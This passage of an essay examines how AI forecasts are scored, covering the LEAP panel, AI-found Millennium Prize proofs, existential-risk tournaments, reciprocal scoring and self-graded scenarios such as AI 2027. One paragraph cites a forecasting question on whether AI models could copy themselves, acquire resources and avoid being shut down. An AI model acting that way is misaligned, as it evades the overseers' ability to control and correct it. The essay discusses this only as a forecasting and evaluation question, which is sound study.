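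The forecast for 2027 may not resolve as "yes" despite these proofs. LEAP's criteria require credible reports by the Clay Institute that AI, or people with substantial help from it, found a solution. As of 9 September, the institute had not accepted the Navier–Stokes proof, according to TekCrispy's *OpenAI Says 10,000 AI Agents Solved a Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The institute's prize rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, general acceptance among mathematicians and a wait of at least two years after publication, so a proof published in September 2026 can't qualify before September 2028.

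In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also worked on LEAP, explains that the rule let him put the chance for 2027 at 2%, although he gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The table shows how his forecasts and the median expert's would score under either ruling.

| By the end of | Median expert | Expert's Brier score if "yes" / "no" | Mayland | Mayland's Brier score if "yes" / "no" |
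|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 0.81 / 0.01 | 2% | 0.96 / 0.0004 |
| 2030 | 20% | 0.64 / 0.04 | 40% | 0.36 / 0.16 |
| 2040 | 60% | 0.16 / 0.36 | 80% | 0.04 / 0.64 |

If the organisers rule "no" for 2027, Mayland will get a nearly perfect score for a forecast that contains almost no information about AI. The experts will score well too, even though AI did what most of them had thought unlikely. The 2030 forecast could have the same problem. Grigori Perelman, who solved the first Millennium problem, was awarded the prize more than seven years after his proof was published. With a similar delay, the institute would not decide on either 2026 proof until late 2033.

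Mayland's reading isn't the only possible one, though. The criteria mention a report that someone has found a solution, and the Clay Institute could issue one before it awards a prize. If panellists interpreted the question in different ways, the median of 10% combines forecasts about solving the problem with forecasts about the Clay Institute's procedures. Mayland suspected that the detailed criteria had led other people to give lower figures for 2030.

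The proof of the Riemann hypothesis would also raise the question of what counts as help. A majority of five specialists would have to agree that the AI's part was original, important and unlikely to have arisen without AI. Alpöge says he guided the search and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026). Specialists could reasonably disagree about whether he would have found that step himself. The Navier–Stokes proof avoids this difficulty because AI agents produced it.

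Other forecasts of the same kind of event were also too late. In June 2026, three months before the Navier–Stokes proof, the median forecast of seventeen forecasters on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was December 2035. Part of that gap may again be procedural, because the proof has to appear in a peer-reviewed journal to count.

LEAP still provides a better record than Grace's survey did. Someone who gave the problem a 50% chance of being solved by 2050 can call its solution in 2026 an early surprise without explaining further. The LEAP panellists gave probabilities for dates close enough to check, and their written reasons let readers see what they had got wrong. Without his explanation, Mayland's 2% would look like a severe misjudgement of AI.

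### Forecasts of a future poll

The panel's most quoted forecasts are harder to hold anyone to. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that the median expert expected AGI by 2050, and the median superforecaster by 2047. It had defined AGI as a commercial system that beats professionals at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour. (A footnote to the announcement gives a different definition, with "top human performance" in place of the 90th percentile.)

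The 2050 date is also conditional. Experts first estimated the chance that most LEAP panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median was 80%. Assuming this happens, their median forecasts were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these by 80% gives rough overall chances of 20%, 40% and 60%, so the overall chance would not pass 50% until the late 2050s.

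This date is later than the one from Grace's 2023 survey, although that survey asked about HLMI, a much harder target that includes physical work. LEAP also includes many people outside AI research, and its panelists had to predict when a majority of the panel would agree that the technology had arrived, which could happen years after it did. The later date therefore doesn't show that experts lost confidence during three years of fast progress.

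An opinion poll will therefore decide whether the AGI forecast was right. LEAP will also use a poll to settle a question about 2030, for which it describes worlds of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. Panellists forecast what share of the panel would choose each description at the end of that year, and the average forecast for "rapid" was 23%. Murphy and colleagues first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, which is a different quantity. A panellist who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and the rest "moderate" would answer 23%. So would one who thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose "rapid" and a 77% chance that nobody will. But the first panellist sees no chance that rapid progress will be the panel's verdict. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* show that the institute corrected its report after readers pointed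 out the error.

A panel vote can still resolve a forecast, but it rewards panellists for predicting how their colleagues will vote. If the panel is slow to recognise an important change in AI, a panellist who sees it first must predict that the others will be slow in order to score well.

LEAP's main advantage should be that it asks the same people again. Grace's 2022 and 2023 surveys can show only that two groups gave different answers. In spring 2026, LEAP for the first time repeated a question from its first survey. The question asked how large AI's effect on society will be by 2040, on a scale where 8 stands for inventions like electricity and 9 for ones like agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Three-quarters of participants changed their answer by no more than one point.

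The researchers could therefore see who had changed their minds and by how much, but they will never find out who was right to do so. Under LEAP's rules, nobody will resolve this question because it is too subjective. LEAP instead offers ten $200 prizes for the most thoughtful written reasons. Repeating the Millennium question would be more informative. Panellists who had said 10% in 2025 would have to decide how much to change their forecasts for 2030 in light of the 2026 proofs, and by January 2031 anyone could check whether those who changed their forecasts most had been right.

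## Whether short-run accuracy supports long-run forecasts

Anyone can check a forecast for 2030 within a few years. Most people who make forecasts for 2100 will be dead by then, so readers tend to judge those forecasts by the forecaster's record on shorter-term questions. By this reasoning, a superforecaster who correctly predicted elections and oil prices a year ahead also deserves more trust on the chance of human extinction this century. That holds only if short-range skill carries over to long-range questions. Skilled forecasters also have to agree about the long run, because otherwise readers can't use their records to choose between their estimates.

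### Accuracy and estimates of extinction

The most direct evidence on whether superforecasters and experts agree comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave human extinction by 2100 a 6% chance and the median superforecaster 1%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a short period, the figures were 20% and 9%. Few participants changed their minds.

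After 38 of the shorter-range questions had resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute sorted participants into quarters by accuracy and compared their estimates of several risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. A reader who relied on the most accurate participants would therefore have had no clear reason to choose between the 1% and 6% estimates.

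With 169 people, a correlation near zero has a margin of error of about 0.15 either way. The true link between skill and estimated risk could be stronger than that range suggests, because luck in the scores pulls any correlation towards zero. The scores came from only 38 questions, too few to measure skill well, and several, such as those on AI benchmarks, weren't independent. If three-quarters of the variation in scores came from luck, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.15, and a study of this size would miss it about half the time.

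The result is about what accurate forecasters believe about 2100, and nobody knows yet whether they are right. The institute plans to compare the same people's accuracy on questions for 2024, 2030 and 2050, which would directly test whether short-run accuracy predicts long-run accuracy. The last comparison will come 28 years after the tournament.

The institute also looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers might narrow the two sides' disagreement about AI. Ezra Karger, its research director, describes the project in an interview, Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The 22 participants each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the topic. The concerned group put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. (The Forecasting Research Institute's written summary gives 20% and 0.12%.)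 The participants expected the answer to the best single question to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

One question was whether an independent evaluator would conclude that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this a 1% chance and said that it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. To be consistent, they should lower their estimate only to about 0.09% if the answer is no. They expected to learn almost nothing by 2030 because they were already nearly sure of the answer.

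The two groups disagreed less about the distant future. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the concerned group gave a 40% chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome from AI, and the sceptics gave 30%. Much of their disagreement is therefore about timing, so it is odd that near-term evidence would move them so little.

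### Accuracy over longer horizons

Data from question platforms barely show the expected decline in accuracy as forecasts extend further ahead. The blogger niplav, in *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, analysed about 45,000 forecasts each from Metaculus and PredictionBook, a less formal site, with ranges from a day to ten years. The correlation between a forecast's range and its Brier score was 0.02 on Metaculus and −0.02 on PredictionBook, where a positive figure means that longer-range forecasts did worse. When niplav compared whole questions, those with longer ranges had slightly better scores on both sites, though the difference on Metaculus could easily be due to chance.

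Long-range forecasts can score better than short-range ones even if distance makes forecasting harder, because people ask different questions about next week and next decade. A forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain tomorrow gets a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better, but one who gives Switzerland a 2% chance of abolishing its army within ten years will probably score 0.0004. If most long-range questions on a site are about such unlikely events, forecasts will seem to become more accurate the further ahead they look.

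niplav avoided this problem by comparing forecasts on the same question, and found that forecasts made closer to the question's resolution were generally more accurate on both sites. But the data couldn't establish how quickly accuracy fades with range. For Metaculus, one type of curve implied that forecasts become no better than guesses after 4.4 years on average, and another implied about 5 × 10²⁰ years.

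*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) provides longer-range evidence. In 1988, 13 people estimated the chances that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people answered similar questions, as well as 40 questions about changes to national borders. The table gives the average Brier scores. The baseline is set with hindsight and assigns every case a probability equal to the observed frequency of change.

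| Years ahead | Nuclear: baseline | Non-experts | Experts | Borders: baseline | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 25 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Scores were worse for longer forecasts partly because more events had time to happen, so skill relative to the baseline is a better guide. Between 10-year and 25-year forecasts, the experts' skill fell from about 0.7 to 0.5 on nuclear weapons and from about 0.4 to 0.1 on borders. Nuclear experts outperformed non-experts at both 5 and 25 years, while border experts had no advantage at any forecast length.

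This is the best support so far for trusting people on distant questions because they did well on near ones, at least within one subject. But some of the persistence is automatic, because Pakistan's 1998 nuclear tests counted as a "yes" for the 5-, 10- and 25-year forecasts made in 1997, so anyone who saw them coming got credit on all three. All the nuclear changes also came from only three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they asked easy questions about a calm period of history to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success.

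The study provides little evidence about tiny risks, because forecasters had to answer in steps of ten percentage points and rounded 65% of their answers to zero. Its question about nuclear war produced a result similar to the 2022 tournament's. In 1997, nuclear experts gave nuclear war a 5% chance within 10 years, compared with 13% from the other forecasters, and scored better when no war occurred. Yet the two groups gave similar estimates for the next 100 years, 40% and 42%. As in the tournament, knowing which group had been more accurate didn't help readers choose between long-run estimates.

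A single war by 2007 would also have reversed the ranking, giving the experts an average Brier score of 0.85 on the question and the others 0.73.

### Scoring forecasters against one another

One option for researchers who can't wait for a long-run outcome is to choose better short-range questions. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts to map which near-term events would be most informative about AI risk. This approach still leaves the long-run forecast unscored.

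Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed scoring that forecast against other people's forecasts. Their procedure works as follows:

1. An organiser recruits people with strong records and divides them into two groups that can't compare answers.
2. Each person predicts the median forecast of the other group, for example on the chance of a catastrophe by 2100.
3. The organiser pays each person according to the squared distance between that prediction and the other group's actual median.

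Suppose the other group's median is 8%. A forecaster who said 10% gets a penalty of (0.10 − 0.08)², or 0.0004, and one who said 30% gets 0.0484. Forecasters can learn their scores within days. The method relies on each forecaster expecting the other group to work hard and come close to the truth. If she expects this, her best guess about their answer is her own best guess about the truth, and she should report it.

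But the payments reward agreement, and people can agree on a bad answer. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if all three match. They can say zero without any effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Whichever of these answers all three give, none of them gains by switching alone. The problem disappears if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling and that anyone who does it will reach the same figure, because they then have to do it too in order to win.

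Hard work doesn't protect the group against an error that everyone shares. In the formal model, each forecaster receives a signal drawn from a normal distribution with mean θ, the true answer, and variance 1/e, where e is her effort. She chooses her forecast f to maximise

−α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e)

Here f̄ is the average of everyone's forecasts, α is how much the forecaster cares about the truth, π is the size of the prize and C(e) is the cost of effort. Because signals centre on the truth, her own signal is also her best guess of the average, so she reports it. A larger prize leads to more effort and more precise signals.

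Now suppose everyone relies on the same flawed data, so the signals centre on θ + b, and nobody knows about b. The forecasters behave as before, and their average forecast is θ + b. If the true number of deaths is 500 million and the data miss 300 million of them, the forecasts gather around 200 million. A bigger prize induces more effort, but effort reduces only the variance, so the forecasters agree more closely on the wrong number.

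Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for matching another group's median, so a forecaster who spots an error in that median loses money by reporting it. Suppose she believes the chance of a catastrophe is 10% but expects the median to be 2%. Her expected penalty is 0.0064 higher if she reports 10% than if she reports 2%. Under the ordinary Brier score, it would be 0.0064 higher if she reported 2%. Reciprocal scoring reverses her incentive when an independent opinion would be most valuable.

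Karger and colleagues foresee this and offer two remedies. For private information, they recommend large teams that share what they find. If each of the 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Sharing helps less when everyone has the facts but misreads them in the same way. For bias, they recommend recruiting people with strong track records, since these forecasters have been well calibrated before. But their records come from short-range questions. The method therefore can't replace the assumption that short-run accuracy carries over to a question about 2100, because it relies on that assumption.

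Reciprocal scoring did well in an experiment with questions that resolved within a month. In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities for 30 June, such as temperatures, share prices and Covid cases. They promised $100 to the five best forecasters in each of two groups. They scored one group against the real outcomes and the other, the reciprocal scoring group, against the answers of 17 superforecasters. A third group knew that accuracy wouldn't count. On the main measure, the median errors of the first two groups were almost identical (−0.53 and −0.52, where lower is better), and both beat the third group's −0.34. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, the reciprocal scoring group did slightly but significantly worse than the group scored against real outcomes.

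The experiment shows that the method can motivate people about as well as real outcomes do. But the superforecasters were a good target because they were much more accurate than everyone else on these questions. Nobody has shown that they are a good target for questions about human extinction.

A later proposal, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), recommends pairing every long-range question with a reciprocal one, which asks participants to predict other participants' views. It calls accuracy on reciprocal questions a "silver standard", advises treating it warily, and suggests checking whether people who do well on these questions also predict real events. The 2022 tournament used reciprocal questions, and the people who did best on them gave lower estimates of every catastrophic and extinction risk. Accuracy on the 38 resolved questions had no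 such link with estimated risk. An organiser who trusted the silver standard would therefore have favoured the low estimates, although the real outcomes gave no reason to.

The link may be partly mechanical. People tend to assume that others think as they do, so those whose own views are near the median will find it easier to guess other people's views. If most participants gave low estimates and a minority gave very high ones, the minority would do worse at this task even if they were right about the risk. The newsletter Predictions doubted that predicting other people's views is an adequate substitute for accuracy, and said the tournament's long-range forecasts read more like opinion polls.

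### Whether governments should use the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by counting similar past events, as a car insurer does, or by calculating it from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do for an asteroid. There are no past cases of human extinction caused by AI, and no well-tested theory from which to calculate its probability. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that putting a number on it makes speculation look like measurement.

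They add that nobody can measure a forecaster's skill on rare or unique events, and the arithmetic supports this. Suppose two people forecast 38 unrelated disasters, one giving each a 1% chance and the other 0.1%. If the first is right, there is still a 68% chance that none of the disasters happens. It would take about 300 such questions to have a 95% chance of seeing even one disaster. Forecasts of extinction are even harder to assess, because they can be scored only if people survive, in which case a forecast of 0% always scores best.

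Karger replies, in the interview by Rodriguez and Harris, that governments already rely on forecasts of these risks without writing them down. When legislators hold hearings on AI and extinction, they assume the risk is large enough to matter but seldom say how large they think it is. A published estimate gives others something definite to disagree with, and researchers can track how it changes. He compares this with surveys of economists' inflation expectations, which have run since the 1960s. The comparison is limited because statisticians publish the actual inflation rate, so economists can find out whether they were wrong. Karger himself says researchers don't yet know how to elicit very small probabilities well.

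The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* makes a different objection, arguing that governments can't set "speculative" risks apart and give them low priority. The objection has some force. A government that ignores a risk because nobody can measure it is in practice treating the risk as very small, and it has no more evidence for a very small probability than for 6%.

People can revise a recorded estimate, as Karger hopes, but they need evidence to do so, and his project suggests such evidence will be scarce before 2030. The stronger reason to record estimates is that some decisions don't need precise ones. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, points out that policymakers can ask experts for things other than probabilities. For instance, they can work out how likely a catastrophe would have to be for a policy to be worth its cost.

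Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, and a $10 billion policy would halve its chance of happening. The policy pays for itself if that chance is above 0.02%. The tournament's estimates of 9% and 20% would both exceed that threshold even if they were a hundred times too high. Narayanan and Kapoor could also accept such a policy if it did some good in a world without the risk. But if halving the chance cost $7 trillion, the break-even point would be 14%. The policy would then be worth its cost on the experts' estimate but not on the superforecasters', and neither group has the kind of track record that could settle which estimate to use.

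## Scenarios and yearly predictions graded by their own authors

A forecast for 2100 is hard to score because the answer comes so late. Scenarios are also hard to score, but because they make so many claims. If a scenario contains twenty independent details and each has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all twenty are right is only 12%, so an error somewhere in the scenario is weak evidence against the people who wrote it. Readers can still check the details one at a time. In 2026 several AI forecasters checked their own well-known forecasts this way.

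### AI 2027 and the pace of progress

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe a fictional company, OpenBrain, that automates programming early in 2027 and builds superintelligence by the end of that year. They wrote the scenario after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than a hundred people. Their stated goal was "predictive accuracy", whereas Kahn had said that his scenarios weren't predictions. They wrote that concrete claims would let people work out years later who had been right.

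They published their first grades ten months later, in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each quantity they estimated a "pace of progress" multiplier. If a company's revenue takes a year to reach a level it reaches in six months in the scenario, the multiplier is 0.5. They concluded that, overall, AI was progressing at about 65% of the predicted pace. The table gives some of the results.

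| Quantity | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-Bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025, from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company reaches a value of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Computing power | Rapid growth | Mostly on pace, though probably no training run much larger than GPT-4.5's |
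| How much AI speeds up AI research | Rising through 2025 | Far behind |

The 65% depends on the averaging method. Seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on pace, so Kokotajlo and colleagues combined the predictions within each category before averaging the categories. This gave between 58% and 66%. Without this grouping, the fifteen predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They sensibly preferred the lower, less flattering figures because they were less uncertain about how much computing power companies would have than about how capable it would make AI.

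The choice matters because they use the multiplier to re-date the story. The scenario's takeoff, the period from automated programming to superintelligence, starts at the beginning of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, those 21 months become 32, and the takeoff starts near the end of 2027. The averaging method alone moves the start by eleven months, from May 2027 at 84% to April 2028 at 58%.

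One grade depends on which curve is used, because the AI Futures Project had published an incorrect graph of the length of coding task that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time. Progress was at 0.66 of the predicted pace when measured against the published curve, and at 1.04 when measured against a typical run of the model behind the scenario. The second figure is the better test of what the forecasters believed, but readers in April 2025 had seen the published curve, and a strict grader would hold the forecasters to it. The AI Futures Project reported both figures and admitted the mistake.

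The worst result was for uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up AI research, with a multiplier of 17%. The newsletter Second Thoughts argued that this was the most important number, because the scenario's events in 2027 follow from AI improving AI. Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland replied in the comments that the result looked worse than it was, because they had since decided their estimate for early 2025 had been too high.

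Suppose, as an invented example, that forecasters think AI makes research 20% faster today and predict 30% by the end of the year. They later decide that the true starting figure was 10%, and that it has now reached 22%. Uplift has risen by two of the predicted ten points when measured from the published start, but by twelve when measured from the corrected one. So the low multiplier means that AI was helping researchers less than the scenario assumed, not that its usefulness to them had stalled. In a scenario where each speed-up leads to the next, a late start delays everything after it.

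### Sentences that are hard to fail

Much of *AI 2027* has no numbers. The AI Futures Project went through the scenario's text about 2025 almost sentence by sentence and judged most of it to be on pace.

Some predictions deserved the grade. The scenario predicted that coding agents would change programmers' work while general assistants, the kind that order food or fill in a spreadsheet, would struggle to find users, and that is roughly what happened. Other predictions could hardly have failed. One described a company writing down rules for its model's behaviour and training the model to follow them, which the graders admitted was already true when they published it. Another was that people would give coding agents instructions through Slack or Teams. The graders saw no great amount of that, but thought the spirit of the prediction was correct. They marked one prediction as a definite miss.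 The scenario put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and they judged the real lead to be two months at most.

Readers of the AI Futures Project's blog disputed several of the grades. One pointed out that nobody had defined "frequently" in the claim that companies would update their models frequently. Another objected to the "on track" grade for biological weapons, which was based on OpenAI and Anthropic raising their official risk levels. Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out the need for stricter safeguards, which is much weaker than finding that its model could help terrorists.

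The sharpest objection concerned Agent-1, the model that OpenBrain finishes in late 2025. A reader argued that, according to the project's own graph, Agent-1 could complete tasks that take a person between a week and a month. No real model came close, so the reader questioned how the claims about Agent-1 could be mostly right. They could be because a phrase such as "great at helping with AI research" also fits a much weaker model. If the graders had asked whether Agent-1 existed yet, they would have had to say no.

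### The scenario's 2026

In August the AI Futures Project graded the scenario again, in its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, and put the pace at 70–90%. This isn't strictly comparable with the 65% from February, because the graders had dropped two sets of predictions. Dropping the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the SWE-Bench miss, would tend to raise the average, while dropping the computing predictions for late 2025, where the scenario had done well, would tend to lower it.

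The next table compares Kokotajlo and colleagues' chapter on 2026 with events up to early December.

| Scenario for 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| AI makes progress in algorithms 50% faster early in the year | Uncertain, probably less |
| AI is bad at video games it hasn't played before | Out of date by September, when GPT-6 Astra did better than typical human testers on unfamiliar games |
| China merges its AI companies' research under state direction | No sign of it |
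| The best Chinese models are about six months behind | About seven months in August |
| The leading company can keep out criminal hackers and disloyal staff | Not by August, in the graders' view |
| Leading company's annualised revenue is $38 billion in September | About $65 billion (Anthropic) |
| AI takes some jobs and creates others | No large effect on total employment by October |
| The US Defense Department quietly begins hiring the leading company | It had signed a public contract with OpenAI in June 2025 |

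The revenue and employment rows are based on Todd, who counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts of the period. The scenario also includes a 30% rise in the stock market, though it doesn't name an index, and a protest of 10,000 people against AI in Washington. Both will be easy to check after the end of the year. The chapter's largest omission is AI proving famous mathematical conjectures, which was the most surprising thing AI did in 2026.

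The graders called the section on China "more of a miss". Their largest numerical error was on public concern about AI, which had not grown at all in the opinion poll they chose. They wondered whether they should have picked another measure, since more people do seem to be thinking about AI. They may be right, but forecasters who reconsider only the measures on which they did badly will end up with a flattering record. Revenue, which they predicted well, is also a debatable measure.

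The scenario now looks far ahead of events on the length of coding tasks AI can complete. In its typical trajectory, that length reaches about 120 hours, or three working weeks, at an 80% success rate by the end of 2026. Todd thought in October that his own forecast of six hours was on track. If the length doubled every four months, a twentyfold gap would mean a delay of almost a year and a half. The delay is shorter if growth speeds up along the trajectory, so an overall pace of 70–90% is compatible with a gap this wide. METR is running out of tasks long enough to measure the best models, so the true figure could be well above six hours.

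A reader of Second Thoughts argued that *AI 2027* tells two stories, an ordinary one that runs until early 2027 and then a sudden leap, and that getting the first right is little evidence for the second. The newsletter similarly argued that people who expect an explosion and people who expect slow, complicated change predict much the same things until AI is very strong. Lifland partly disagreed. He expects evidence before then that favours one side, though he worries that few people will change their minds, because none of it will be decisive. The newsletter and Lifland are probably both right, so good marks for 2025 and 2026 should raise confidence in the 2027 chapter only a little.

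### Moving the date

The AI Futures Project writes a detailed scenario, waits, and checks whether events are roughly on track or heading somewhere else. If they are roughly on track, it shifts the dates to match the observed pace. The weak point is the judgment that events are "roughly on track", because without a rule for when a scenario has failed, its authors can keep reporting for years that it is coming true slightly later than predicted.

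They have done better than that so far, because they publish their own forecasts separately from the story. They define an Automated Coder as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They gave faster progress on coding tasks as the main reason. By August, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030.

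They had moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier in 2026, so they weren't simply postponing a failed prophecy. A wrong probability distribution is also harder to explain away than a wrong storyline. In August Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive by April 2030, and if it hasn't arrived by then, readers can count that against him. But hardly anything that happens this decade could count heavily against Lifland's forecast, because the middle 80% of his distribution runs from June 2027 to October 2070.

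Since August, the AI Futures Project has also made its forecasts conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down, which gives it a new way to excuse a missed forecast. The forecasters think this condition makes the forecasts more informative, and it does separate a technical question from a political one. But if a law or a cautious company delays AI by even a few months, grading the forecasts will require judging when the Automated Coder would have arrived without the delay, which nobody can look up.

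The scenario differed from its authors' beliefs from the start. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to it "to prevent misunderstandings", explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder, had been 2030. A forecaster with those beliefs should expect events to run slower than the scenario. At 65% of its pace, the takeoff would begin around the end of 2027, later than in the scenario but more than two years before Lifland's median. The grade therefore doesn't measure the authors' optimism, and the title had left most readers with a date that some of the scenario's authors thought too early.

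### Eight years of yearly predictions

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review from the investment firm Air Street Capital, has the longest of these self-kept records. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the following edition grades them. The authors never edit a prediction after publication, and they give a reason for every grade.

Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, they counted 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses, a score of 48% if only full hits count and 57% with half credit for the partial ones. Self-graders have the most freedom when they give partial grades, and the authors advise readers to treat theirs with suspicion. This advice is most relevant to the latest batch, the ten predictions made in 2025. Two were hits, five were partly right and three were misses, so the score is 20% or 45% depending on the rule.

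The report attaches no probabilities to its predictions, so nobody can test its calibration. It is also hard to say whether 48% is good. The authors argue that a coin flip is the wrong comparison because most of their predictions are about unusual events, such as a particular takeover falling through. If informed people would have given those events a 20% chance on average, 48% is impressive. But nobody asked them at the time. Muehlhauser found the same gap in the record of Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations. Someone who had bet against all 69 predictions would have won 36 times under the strict rule.

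The authors believe many of their missed predictions were too early. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war within a year, but this did not happen until 2022. They still count the prediction as a miss because they hold that a forecast must be able to fail on timing alone. This standard is stricter than that of RAND's retrospective on Delphi, which ignored the predicted dates.

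By subject, their predictions about companies and products did best, at 75% with half credit, and those about geopolitics and investment did worst, at 38%. There were only four predictions in each of the two weak subjects, so one lucky call would have changed the picture. (The breakdown by subject also adds up to 57 predictions where it should have 59, a slip that anyone can spot because the authors published the counts.)

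The clearest miss in *AI 2027*'s chapter on 2026 is about the Chinese state, and Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), was also weaker on politics. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that its technical claims held up but most of its political and cultural ones didn't. Kokotajlo foresaw chatbots, models that reason by writing notes to themselves, and the cost of the largest training runs. He also foresaw sweeping export controls on AI chips, but has acknowledged that AI propaganda was less effective than he had feared. Nardo argues that technical forecasters do well by extending steady trends, and that politics has few of those. She adds that politics will increasingly determine what happens with AI. If so, a good record up to 2026 is a weaker guide to the accuracy of the same people's next forecasts.

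### Cotra's ten tasks

Unlike the State of AI Report's predictions, each of Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026 has a probability. Besides forecasting revenue and benchmark results, she chose five kinds of task in January and named an easier and a harder version of each. She gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance for each harder one. In Planned Obsolescence (2026), she reported the status of these forecasts as of 13 August.

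| Kind of task | Easier version (80%) | Harder version (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play *Pokémon* as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at *Slay the Spire 2*: not yet |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party: unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests: clearly not |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: close | Make a ten-minute film fit for a festival: not yet |
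| Designing games | Make a passable two-hour visual novel: probably | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure: not yet |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 olympiad: done | Write a paper good enough for a top journal: ambiguous |

The prediction about the paper was sensible but proved hard to grade. AI had settled more than a dozen open questions by August, and Cotra was ready to call the task done. Several people then replied to her on X that they doubted AI systems could explain their results well enough to write the paper unaided. She had been thinking of the mathematics when she made the forecast, so she judged it "beaten in spirit" and left the formal answer open. The prediction about the birthday party is also unclear, because every step seems within reach of current systems but she found no documented case of one doing the whole job.

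Four of the ten items were therefore unsettled, and Cotra's score depends heavily on them. Assuming none of the other harder tasks gets done by the end of the year, her Brier score is an excellent 0.04 if the three unsettled easier tasks count as done and the paper doesn't. If all four rulings go the other way, it is 0.28, worse than if she had given every item a 50% chance. Cotra judges the items herself, with help from two AI models. She hasn't favored herself in any obvious way, since she sided with the stricter model on the birthday party, and counting the paper as done would hurt her score.

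Cotra's overall impression was that AI was reaching her milestones 30–50% faster than she had expected. This doesn't conflict with the AI Futures Project's finding that AI was slower than predicted, because each multiplier depends as much on the forecast as on the technology's progress. Events in 2026 fell between what Cotra expected and what *AI 2027* described.

The most useful part of her self-grading came earlier. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), written only weeks after the forecasts, explains why her figure for programming tasks was already too low. When she made the forecast, the best model could do tasks of about five hours half the time. She had assumed two doublings a year, the rough trend since 2019, which gives 20 hours by December, and had rounded up to 24. The pace in 2025 alone, a doubling every three and a half months, would have given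 about 54. By February a new model had reached about 12 hours. (The uncertainty range was 5 to 66 hours, and METR, where she now works, had first announced 14.5 and then corrected a bug.) She concluded that she should have relied on the trend over the latest year instead of the latest seven, a lesson that forecasters can apply to their next forecast and that a score alone wouldn't have taught.

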